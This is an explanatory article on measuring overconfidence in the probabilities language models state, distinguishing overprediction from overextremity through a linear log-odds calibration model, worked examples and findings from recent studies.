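# Overprediction and overextremity: measuring overconfidence in the probabilities language models state

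## Stated probabilities and what calibration means

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. Meteorologists and psychologists measured it in people for much of the twentieth century, and researchers now measure it in the language models behind chatbots. Chatbots write wrong answers about as fluently as right ones, so a stated probability is very useful to a reader who cannot check the answer, provided the model is well calibrated. If it is, about nine in ten of the answers it marks "90%" are right. If only three in four are right, researchers call the model overconfident, a label that covers more than one kind of error.

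### The number a model writes and the numbers behind it

A stated probability is a number that a model writes in its answer to express how likely something is. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the idea as "verbalized probability"; many later papers call it "verbalized confidence". In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 is asked "What is 952 – 55?", answers 897, and adds a confidence of 61%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counted 53 relevant papers since 2022, most of which use only numbers, not words such as "probably".

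A model also computes probabilities that it never writes down. It writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can turn them into a confidence score in several ways. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true or false, and dividing the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". A stated number is also made of tokens, so a model that writes "95" has produced a 9 and then a 5, and it gave a probability to each alternative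 digit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over those alternatives to get a finer score than two digits can give.

The confidence a model states mostly doesn't reflect the token probabilities of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Six indices built from the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in the model's stated confidence, while the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer explained 38%.

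The two kinds of number also measure different things. Lin and colleagues point out that token probabilities express uncertainty over wordings, so if a claim has twenty natural phrasings, each may get a low probability even when the claim itself is close to certain. The token score of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang kept fixed the answers that five open models gave to four sets of questions, and changed only the preceding text. When the answers followed the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, and it was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, the average was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers thus look underconfident or overconfident depending on the text the evaluator puts before them. In *Confidence Calibration in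 Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered a further problem with step-by-step reasoning. Once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the token "C" is very likely to come next, whatever the chance that C is right.

Kumaran and colleagues note that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities. For most commercial chatbots, outside evaluators therefore have to use the stated probability, which is also the number users see.

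### Hypotheses, outcomes and calibration

To score a model's probabilities, an evaluator chooses true-or-false statements, called designated hypotheses, and the model gives each one a probability from 0 to 100%. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a test from 96,000 designated hypotheses in biology, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. A published measurement that the model does not see determines whether the evidence supports each hypothesis, and this result is the outcome. The outcome rate is the share of hypotheses in a test that turn out true. Igoe and colleagues chose their hypotheses so that this rate is 50%.

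In many studies, the model instead states the probability that the answer it has just given is right. This is own-answer confidence, and its outcome rate is the model's accuracy. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human forecasters, gives an example of both kinds of question. "Absinthe is a precious stone. What is the probability that this statement is true?" asks for the probability of a designated hypothesis. "What is absinthe?", followed by a request for the probability that the reply is correct, asks for own-answer confidence.

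A model is calibrated if, of the things to which it gives 80%, 80% come true, and likewise for every other value it uses. In symbols, write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false. Perfect calibration means that for every value v the model states,

E[y | p = v] = v,

that is, among the cases where the model stated v, the average outcome is v.

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. A single false hypothesis does not show that the 70% probability assigned to it was wrong. But Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions of which only 25 are true, and that judge is plainly wrong. Calibration also does not determine one correct probability for a given case. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that one calibrated predictor may put the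 chance of rain at 60% when another puts it at 30%. One forecaster may know only the season while another has seen the radar, and over a year both forecasters' probabilities can match how often it rains.

### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve, which machine-learning papers often call a reliability diagram, plots how often hypotheses are true against the probability the model stated for them. The curve can still be drawn the way Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, by collecting many probabilities for items with known answers, grouping similar values into bins, and plotting the share of true items in each bin against the bin's average stated probability. The table gives the points of such a curve for an invented model that judged 500 hypotheses, 100 at each of five probabilities.

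| Stated probability | Hypotheses that came true | Stated minus observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 of 100 | −3 points |
| 30% | 27 of 100 | +3 points |
| 50% | 40 of 100 | +10 points |
| 70% | 55 of 100 | +15 points |
| 90% | 76 of 100 | +14 points |

A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal on a graph with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed rate on the vertical axis. The stated probability is too high at points below the diagonal and too low at points above it. The invented model's curve starts slightly above the diagonal, crosses it between 10% and 30%, and then runs well below it.

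Two summary numbers are in common use. The mean gap is the average stated probability minus the outcome rate:

mean gap = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ),

where N is the number of hypotheses and the sum runs over all of them. The invented model's average stated probability is 50% and its outcome rate is 211 in 500, or 42.2%, so its mean gap is +7.8 points. For own-answer confidence the mean gap is average confidence minus accuracy. Michael and colleagues, who tested 11 models on six sets of questions, report an average confidence of 88% against 79% of answers correct, a mean gap of 9 points.

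Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the distance between stated probability and observed rate in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the distances with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |average stated probability in bin m − observed rate in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of hypotheses in bin m. For the invented model this is (3 + 3 + 10 + 15 + 14)/5, or 9 points. It exceeds the mean gap because the −3 in the first row no longer cancels part of the rest. A model with large errors in opposite directions can have a mean gap of zero and a large ECE.

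Researchers usually compare methods by ECE. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used it to compare ChatGPT's stated probabilities with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with one another. On trivia questions, the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.068 and the sampled shares had an ECE of 0.140. Comparisons like this are fragile. When Kim and Kang moved the point at which they read the token score, whether stated or token confidence had the better ECE changed in 8 of their 20 combinations. ECE alone also does not show whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues report the mean gap beside it. Lichtenstein and colleagues had made the same criticism of every calibration measure in use in 1976.

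### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing errors near 0% or 100%. The steps from 50% to 59% and from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the second cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred. In log-odds, the second step is much larger than the first. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

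| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | +0.85 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

The log-odds scale is zero at 50% and symmetric about that point. Equal steps multiply the odds by equal factors: going from 50% to 90% multiplies them by nine, and another equal step gives odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. A probability of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. Igoe and colleagues measure how far each new piece of evidence shifts a model's stated probability by subtracting the log-odds before the evidence from the log-odds after.

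### Why calibration is not enough

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Suppose 42% of the hypotheses in a test are true and a model states 42% for every one of them. Its curve is a single point on the diagonal, and its mean gap and ECE are both zero. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe this as "excellent calibration but no information". The model lacks discrimination, which is the ability of its probabilities to separate true hypotheses from false ones, however high or low those probabilities are overall.

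The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often that bet wins. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always states 42% gets 0.5.

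*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the better forecaster can get a worse calibration score. One of the hundred cardinals in a conclave will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred succeeds. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The success rate is 20% among the front-runners and zero among the rest, so the ECE rises from zero to about one percentage point. But the AUROC improves from 0.5 to 0.98, and anyone with a practical interest in the result would want the second forecast.

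The opposite failure occurs in current models, whose stated probabilities can rank hypotheses usefully but still be poorly calibrated. In the biology test, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, so they often ranked true hypotheses above false ones. Igoe and colleagues also computed the models' Brier scores, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, which reward both calibration and discrimination. On this measure, neither model did significantly better than stating 50% for every hypothesis.

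Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. An evaluator who knows the outcomes can fit a correction that stretches, shrinks or shifts the stated probabilities. If the correction keeps their order, the AUROC does not change, so discrimination does not improve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates the effect of limited discrimination with a simulated model whose confidence is well calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in published work. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct answers.

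### The label "overconfident"

Psychologists were asking people to state probabilities long before language models existed. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a study from around 1981, opens with a typical question: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and how probable is it that your answer is correct? In most such studies from the 1970s and 1980s, people's stated certainty exceeded their accuracy. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks they reviewed, among military personnel as well as students. Overconfidence was even greater when people estimated unknown quantities: ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time. The main exception was weather forecasters, who attached probabilities to their forecasts every day and soon saw the results.

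The term "overconfident" comes from that literature and is now usually applied to a model with a positive mean gap or a curve that runs below the diagonal. The term doesn't specify the cause. In the last row of the first table, for example, claims at 90% came true 76% of the time. The model's probabilities may be too high over the whole scale (overprediction), in which case its 10% claims should come true less than 10% of the time. Or they may be too close to 0 and 100% (overextremity), in which case its 10% claims should come true more than 10% of the time. Correcting overprediction means lowering every probability, while correcting overextremity means lowering the high ones and raising the low ones. A model may have both errors. When a test finds a language model overconfident, how much of the error is overprediction and how much is overextremity?

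## Overprediction and overextremity as two separate errors

The names of the two errors come from the psychologists Dale Griffin, Lyle Brenner and Derek Koehler, who study how people judge probabilities. *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Griffin, 2002) shows four typical patterns of miscalibration as lines on a calibration graph. In overprediction, every judged probability is higher than the observed frequency of the events given that probability, and in underprediction every one is lower. The other two errors concern extremity, or distance from 50%. An overextreme judge states probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, and an underextreme judge states them too close to 50%. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea of overextremity to a 2004 chapter by Griffin and Brenner. *Modeling patterns of probability calibration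 with random support theory* (2005), by the same three psychologists, models such patterns. Their 2012 paper, *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments*, uses all four terms together. It links overprediction and underprediction to how often the predicted event happens, and overextremity and underextremity to how informative the evidence is.

To measure both errors, an evaluator needs one number for the level of a judge's probabilities and another for their extremity.

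### The equation

Write p for a stated probability and r for the rate at which hypotheses with that stated probability come true. The equation is

ln(r/(1 − r)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)).

The log-odds of the observed rate r are a linear function of the log-odds of the stated probability p, with intercept a and slope b. Hegeman and colleagues call this the linear in log-odds model and describe it as a calibration curve in the form of an equation. If a = 0 and b = 1, then r = p, which is perfect calibration.

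The intercept a is easiest to interpret at a stated probability of 50%, where the stated log-odds are zero. The slope term drops out, so a equals the log-odds of the observed rate. If a is −0.4, hypotheses given a 50% probability come true 40% of the time. A negative a means overprediction and a positive a means underprediction.

The slope b is the change in the log-odds of the observed rate when the model's stated probability rises by one unit of log-odds. A slope below 1 means that the model's probabilities are further apart than the outcomes justify, which is overextremity, and a slope above 1 means underextremity. When b is 0, the hypotheses come true equally often whatever probability the model states, so its probabilities carry no information about the outcomes. When b is negative, the hypotheses the model rates as more likely come true less often.

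Without logarithms, the equation reads

r/(1 − r) = e^a × (p/(1 − p))^b.

The intercept multiplies the stated odds by a fixed factor, and the slope raises them to a power.

Hegeman and colleagues write α for the slope b and β for the intercept a. The 2012 paper by Brenner and colleagues uses α and β in a different equation, which describes how a judge turns evidence into a probability, so the α and β values in that paper can't be compared with a and b.

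The straight line is an assumption. A model might be well calibrated up to 95% and badly wrong above it, and no choice of a and b would describe that well. The fit needs to be checked when estimating a and b from data.

### Two models that are right 75% of the time at "90%"

Two invented models each have only one of these errors. Model A has a = 0 and b = 0.5, so it is overextreme. Model B has a = −ln 3 (about −1.10) and b = 1, so it overpredicts.

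Model A's observed odds are the square root of its stated odds, and Model B's are its stated odds divided by three. A stated probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The square root of 9 and 9 divided by 3 are both 3, so when either model states 90%, the observed odds are 3 to 1 and the hypothesis comes true 75% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at claims made with 90% confidence could not tell the models apart.

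A stated probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Model A's observed odds are the square root of one ninth, which is 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Model B's are one third of one ninth, which is 1 to 27, or 3.6%. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

| Stated probability | Model A: observed rate | Model B: observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
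| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 43.8% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 99% | 90.9% | 97.1% |

The difference matters to anyone who acts on low probabilities. Suppose an engineer asks for the probability of each of a hundred possible faults and ignores those rated 10%. With Model A, one in four of the ignored faults is real. With Model B, one in 28 is, so the engineer could ignore somewhat more faults than the stated probabilities would justify.

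The two models also need different corrections. Model A's log-odds should be halved, which turns 90% into 75% and 10% into 25% and leaves 50% unchanged. Model B's log-odds should all be reduced by ln 3. Applying Model B's correction to Model A would lower a stated 10% to 3.6%, further from the true rate of 25%. Halving log-odds never moves a probability across 50%, so Model A's yes-or-no answers stay the same. Subtracting ln 3 moves every Model B probability between 50% and 75% below 50%, which changes the answer from yes to no.

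### The shapes of the curve

On an ordinary calibration graph, pure overprediction and pure overextremity produce curves of different shapes. The equation makes every curve meet the diagonal at 0 and 100%, so the curves differ only between those points.

| Error | a and b | Calibration curve |
|---|---|---|
| Overprediction | a below 0, b = 1 | Below the diagonal throughout |
| Underprediction | a above 0, b = 1 | Above the diagonal throughout |
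| Overextremity | a = 0, b below 1 | Above the diagonal up to 50%, below it afterwards; too flat in the middle |
| Underextremity | a = 0, b above 1 | Below the diagonal up to 50%, above it afterwards; too steep in the middle |

The 300 novices in a study by Hegeman and colleagues showed almost pure overextremity when they judged images of white blood cells. Each novice gave the probability that a cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the cells were blasts. In the first hundred judgments, the average slope in the three groups was between 0.275 and 0.291, and the average intercept was between 0.07 and 0.13. With values like these, cells rated 90% are blasts about 67% of the time, and cells rated 10% are blasts about 37% of the time. The small positive intercept is a slight underprediction, which has much less effect than the overextremity.

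The same study has an example of underextremity in an image classifier. The classifier sorted the cells with about 94% accuracy, but its probabilities were much too close to 50% for a system that accurate, because the researchers had trained it on probabilities derived from human judgments. They made a second version by correcting only the slope. More than 80% of its probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%, and the average squared distance between stated probability and observed rate, a standard measure of calibration error, fell from 0.036 to 0.005. Accuracy stayed the same because no probability crossed 50%.

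Most real curves will be mixtures. When b is not exactly 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at one point between 0 and 100%, and the equation gives its position. Write L for the log-odds of the stated probability. At the crossing, the observed log-odds equal the stated ones, so L = a + bL, and therefore

L = a/(1 − b).

In a model that is both overpredicting and overextreme, a is negative and 1 − b is positive, so the curve crosses the diagonal below 50%. The invented model in the first section is an example. It gave probabilities for 500 hypotheses, and of the 100 it put at "90%", 76 were true. Its five points lie almost exactly on the curve with a = −0.4 and b = 0.7, which crosses the diagonal at 21%.

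For such a model, the equation also answers the question of how much each error contributes. Subtract the observed log-odds from the stated ones:

L − (a + bL) = −a + (1 − b)L.

The first term is overprediction, which is the same at every stated probability. The second is overextremity, which grows with distance from 50% and changes sign there. At 90%, where L is 2.20, the invented model's error is 0.40 + 0.66, so overextremity makes up a little over 60% of it. At 10%, the terms are 0.40 and −0.66, which partly cancel, so the stated probability is only slightly too low. At 50%, all of the error is overprediction. Overextremity's share of the error can therefore be given only for a particular stated probability, not for the model as a whole.

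Other mixtures can mislead an evaluator who samples a small part of the scale. If a model is overextreme but underpredicts, with a = +ln 3 and b = 0.5, its "90%" claims come true 90% of the time and look perfectly calibrated, but its "50%" claims come true 75% of the time and its "10%" claims 50% of the time. If a model overpredicts and is underextreme, with a = −ln 3 and b = 2, its stated probabilities are too high below 75% and too low above it. Its "90%" claims come true 96% of the time, so an evaluator who tested only its confident claims would call it underconfident.

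In mixtures, a negative intercept makes the curve lower at every point than it would be with the same slope and an intercept of zero, but it doesn't guarantee that every stated probability is too high.

### What the mean gap and the ECE hide

Suppose Models A and B each state 10% for half of their hypotheses and 90% for the other half, so both have an average stated probability of 50%. For Model A, 25% of the hypotheses given 10% come true, as do 75% of those given 90%. That is 50% overall, so its mean gap is zero even though both stated probabilities are too extreme. For Model B, the rates are 3.6% and 75%, or 39.3% overall, so its mean gap is 0.107.

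The expected calibration error (ECE) ranks the two models in the opposite order. Model A is off by 15 points in both groups, so its ECE is 0.15. Model B is off by 6.4 points in one group and 15 in the other, which average to an ECE of 0.107.

Model A has the smaller mean gap because its two 15-point errors have opposite signs and cancel. Model B overpredicts both times, so its mean gap equals its ECE, as it does for any model that only overpredicts.

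Model B has the better ECE because a stated probability of 10% can be at most 10 percentage points too high, but up to 90 points too low. In log-odds, both models miss by exactly ln 3 at both 10% and 90%. They differ in the direction of the miss at 10%, where Model B's probability is too high and the other model's is too low.

Both summaries also depend on how often a model uses each probability. In the next table, a and b never change.

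| Probabilities stated | A: mean gap | A: ECE | B: mean gap | B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% equally often | 0 | 0.150 | +0.107 | 0.107 |
| Only 90% | +0.150 | 0.150 | +0.150 | 0.150 |
| 50% and 90% equally often | +0.075 | 0.075 | +0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10% four times in five, otherwise 90% | −0.090 | 0.150 | +0.081 | 0.081 |

Model A has the worse ECE in the first row but the better one in the third. Its mean gap is negative in the last row, so someone who reported only this number would call the model underconfident. A test with many unlikely hypotheses can produce a negative gap without any change in the model.

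The ECE is still useful because it measures how far off the stated probabilities are in the test's mix of cases, which a and b alone do not. But it doesn't show what to correct. In the blood-cell experiment, one group of novices practised while seeing the cautious classifier's probabilities, and their ECE was 0.046 lower on a later test without the classifier. Their slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55, about a third of the way to 1, while the small intercept moved to around zero, which shows that they had learned to state less extreme probabilities.

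### Renaming the hypothesis

An evaluator who wants to know whether a drug lowers a gene's activity can ask a model for the probability that it does or that it does not. This choice determines whether the model overpredicts or underpredicts, but not whether it is overextreme.

To prove this, suppose that a model which gives H the probability p gives not-H the probability q = 1 − p. Swapping a statement for its denial turns its odds upside down, and so reverses the sign of the log-odds:

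ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln((1 − p)/p) = −ln(p/(1 − p)).

The same goes for the outcomes. If H comes true at rate r, not-H comes true at rate 1 − r, and the log-odds of that rate are −ln(r/(1 − r)). Now put in the equation for H:

−ln(r/(1 − r)) = −a − b × ln(p/(1 − p)) = −a + b × ln(q/(1 − q)).

This is the equation for not-H. Its intercept is −a and its slope is b, which completes the proof.

Model A has an intercept of zero, so replacing every hypothesis with its denial leaves its curve unchanged. Model B changes from overprediction to underprediction. Hypotheses it gave 10% came true 3.6% of the time, so their denials, which it now gives 90%, come true 96.4% of the time. At 90%, Model B looked overconfident before the replacement and looks underconfident after it, though its probabilities for the original hypotheses have not changed. The mean gap also changes sign. The ECE stays the same, provided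 the bins are mirrored too.

If we say that a model overpredicts, we also have to say which outcome it overpredicts, such as that drugs work, that cells are blasts, or that companies will miss their targets. We can call a model overextreme without specifying an outcome.

Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report summarising work with Varda Liberman, draws a related distinction between two ways of recording judgments. The designated form fixes one coding of the outcomes, such as rain versus no rain, while the inclusive form counts every event together with its complement. Tversky reports that calibration measures from the two forms capture different characteristics of judgment, and that the designated measures depend on the coding. He also separates "specific" from "generic" overconfidence, which correspond roughly to overprediction and overextremity, and warns that they have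 different causes and implications.

In the inclusive form, each of Model B's judgments counts twice, once for H and once for not-H. Half of the entries at 90% are original hypotheses, and 75% of these come true. The other half are denials of hypotheses rated 10%, and 96.4% of these denials come true. Overall, 85.7% of the entries at 90% come true, as do 14.3% of those at 10%. The overprediction disappears and the model appears mildly overextreme, with a slope of about 0.82, although its real slope is 1. An evaluator would get much the same false result by randomly wording half of the hypotheses as denials and then pooling the answers.

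The proof relies on the probabilities of H and not-H adding up to 100%. A language model might lean towards "true" for any statement it receives, and give 70% to H and 60% to not-H. Such a model can overpredict whether the hypotheses are stated as H or as not-H. An evaluator therefore has to know whether an intercept comes from the content of the hypotheses or from a general tendency to agree before treating it as evidence of a bias about drugs or cells.

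### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Many papers on overconfidence, including some on language models, use different terms. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) sorted the psychological literature by three kinds of overconfidence and estimated how many of its empirical studies dealt with each.

Overestimation, the subject of about 64% of the studies, is believing that one did better than one did. For example, a student may believe that five of ten quiz answers were right when only three were. Overplacement, the subject of about 5%, is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others, as when a student guesses that they came top but half the class scored higher. Overprecision, the subject of about 31%, is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Psychologists usually test it by asking people to give ranges for quantities they don't know,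 and the ranges tend to be too narrow.

| Moore and Healy's term | What is too high | Nearest error in a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Belief about one's own score | Overprediction, if the hypothesis is "my answer is right" |
| Overplacement | Belief about one's score relative to others | None |
| Overprecision | Certainty, whatever the belief | Overextremity |

The match is only approximate. Overprediction can apply to any named hypothesis, so a model that gives too high a probability to rain has overpredicted without overestimating its own abilities. Overplacement has no equivalent because a and b involve only one judge.

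Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, took over the first two kinds for tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For overestimation, they gave a model ten questions at a time and compared the number it expected to get right with the number it did. For overplacement, the "others" were personas: the model answered as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The score was

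(confidence for others − accuracy of others) − (confidence for itself − its own accuracy).

This measure is positive when a model overrates the persona more than itself. Its sign is therefore the opposite of Moore and Healy's, who use overplacement to mean rating oneself too high. By this measure, all three models overrated the expert and underrated the layman, although their accuracy hardly changed with the persona.

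Xu and colleagues did not adopt overprecision, which an expected score alone could not have measured. A student who expects 6 out of 10 may be certain of it or may think anything from 3 to 9 quite possible. Moore and Healy therefore define the kinds of overconfidence using the student's whole distribution of beliefs about the score. Overestimation means that the distribution's average is too high, and overprecision means that the distribution is too narrow. The two can occur separately. For example, a student who is certain of having scored 3 but actually scored 6 has underestimated the score and is overprecise about it.

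Overestimation and overprecision can't be separated when confidence is stated for a single answer. Moore and Healy call this the first problem of the field, since about 74% of the studies of overestimation relied on such questions. This is partly because a single probability determines both the average score and its variance, which measures spread. A quiz of one question has a score of 0 or 1, so someone who is right with probability c has an average score of c and a variance of c(1 − c). If a model states 90% and is right 75% of the time, its stated average is too high (0.90 against 0.75), which is overestimation, and its stated variance is too small (0.09 against 0.19), which is overprecision. When confidence and accuracy are both above 50%, any stated confidence that produces one error also produces the other.

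Moore and Healy make the same point without the arithmetic. We can tell the two kinds apart only if a person can be too sure of having done badly. That makes no sense on a question with two options, because a person who is very sure their choice is wrong would choose the other.

For the same reason, such questions make Models A and B harder to tell apart. If each model answers "true" or "false" to every hypothesis and then states its confidence in that answer, a hypothesis rated 10% becomes the answer "false" with 90% confidence, so both models state 90% every time. Model A is right 75% of the time and Model B 85.7%. Each model's record is a single point below the diagonal, without the low end of the scale, where the models differed most. Model B's bias towards "true" is visible only if the evaluator separates the "true" answers from the "false" ones.

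The same limit applies to the nine-point mean gap that Michael and colleagues, including Moore, found in language models. In most of their question sets, the models state their confidence in their own favoured answer, so the gap cannot be divided between overestimation and overprecision. One set instead has 2,000 ready-made answers, half truthful and half deliberately false. The models state the probability that each is correct, so they can be too sure that an answer is wrong as well as too sure that it is right.

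## Choosing the questions and asking for the probabilities

To estimate both a and b, an evaluator needs probabilities from both halves of the scale, all about hypotheses named in the same way. Many tests of language models don't supply these, because the model states its confidence in an answer it chose itself. The wording of the request also affects which numbers a model writes.

### Three question formats

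| Format | Range of replies | Estimate of a | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated hypothesis | 0–100% | Yes, for the named outcome | Yes |
| Choice between two options | 50–100% | Only with a record of which option the model chose | Yes, but overprediction can pass for overextremity |
| Own answer, from several options or none | 0–100%, mostly high | Only for "my answer is right" | Only if the model sometimes gives low confidence |

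When the question designates a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity, the model can give it a probability of 10% or 90%. Every reply contributes to the same curve, so the evaluator can fit both a and b. The intercept may still partly reflect a tendency to agree with any statement, which the evaluator can detect only by also asking for the probability that the hypothesis is false.

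In the two-option format, which psychologists call the half-range method, the model chooses "lowers" or "does not lower" and states its confidence in that choice, from 50 to 100%. This format still gives the correct slope and intercept for Model A, the purely overextreme model of the previous section. The evaluator can detect Model B's overprediction only by analyzing the "lowers" and "does not lower" answers separately.

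Recording which option the model chose restores the full probability scale, but only if the options mean the same thing in every question. When the question is which of two canals is longer, the only labels that stay constant are "first option" and "second option", so an intercept fitted to them would measure a preference for a position in the list.

In the third format, the evaluator asks the model for its confidence in its own answer. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so its confidence can reasonably fall below 50%, and it can fall further when the question lists no options. The evaluator can fit a and b if some replies are below 50%, but a negative value of a then means only that the model is overconfident in its own answers. Low confidence is rare in this format because the model gives the answer it finds most probable.

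### Mixing a hypothesis with its denial

An evaluator might try to cancel a model's tendency to agree by wording a random half of the hypotheses as denials. Pooling the replies then makes Model B look mildly overextreme, as the previous section showed for 10% and 90%. The table extends the calculation to the rest of the scale, assuming that the model uses each probability as often as its complement.

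| Stated probability | True, worded as H | True, worded as not-H | True, pooled | Pure overextremity, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 25% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 56.3% | 34.4% | 33.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 43.8% | 87.5% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| 90% | 75% | 96.4% | 85.7% | 85.3% |

The last two columns differ by less than one percentage point, and telling them apart would take many thousands of replies. Correcting Model B's probabilities from the pooled curve would also give wrong answers. Shrinking its log-odds by a fifth turns 90% into about 85%, but the right figure is 75% for a hypothesis and 96% for a denial.

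The evaluator can prevent this by recording the wording of each question and converting every denial back into the original hypothesis. Randomizing the wording without recording it is worse than using a single wording throughout.

### Bunched replies and replies at the ceiling

A full scale helps only if the model uses it. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked models of the time, including GPT-4, for an answer and a confidence. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

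Newer models still round their probabilities. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three sets of questions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and about nine replies in ten were multiples of five. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100% in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. A probability of 100% has no finite log-odds, so these replies can't be used in the equation for a and b without adjustment.

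Models now differ widely in how often they use the top of the scale. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about land change in satellite images, Gemini 3 Flash gave a confidence of at least 90% in 89% of its runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 55%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in only 2%. Opus 5.5 gave a confidence below 70% in over a third of its runs. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also found that GPT-5.6-Sol put almost all its answers at 90–100%, while Claude Fable 5 spread them more widely. An evaluator therefore has to plot the probabilities stated by the model under test before fitting anything to them.

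We can't tell overprediction from overextremity when the replies bunch at one value, as with Models A and B at 90%. In Dai and Wang's test, GPT-5.2's most frequent reply was 95%, and it was right 85% of the time when it gave that number. The stated log-odds are 2.94 and the observed log-odds are 1.73. Pure overprediction with a = −1.21 fits this point exactly, and so does pure overextremity with b = 0.59. The two explanations differ at low probabilities. Hypotheses rated 10% would come true 3% of the time under pure overprediction and 22% of the time under pure overextremity.

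Small models often state near-maximum confidence in almost every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of the usable replies stated a confidence of 95% or above, and two models never went below 50%. Replacing the percentages with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", did not help, as five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, down from 59–76%. The prompt for the verbal classes asked the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" but did not tell it to answer the question, which may explain much of the drop.

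Two well-separated stated probabilities are more useful than one, because a line can be drawn through them. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Google's small Gemma 3 4B model on confidence levels derived from how often its repeated answers were correct. Before training, 97.7% of its replies stated confidence at the ceiling. Afterwards it almost always stated either 5% or 95%, about equally often. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%. In log-odds, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.42 and an intercept of −0.02, which is nearly pure overextremity. However, two points are too few to test whether the relationship is linear.

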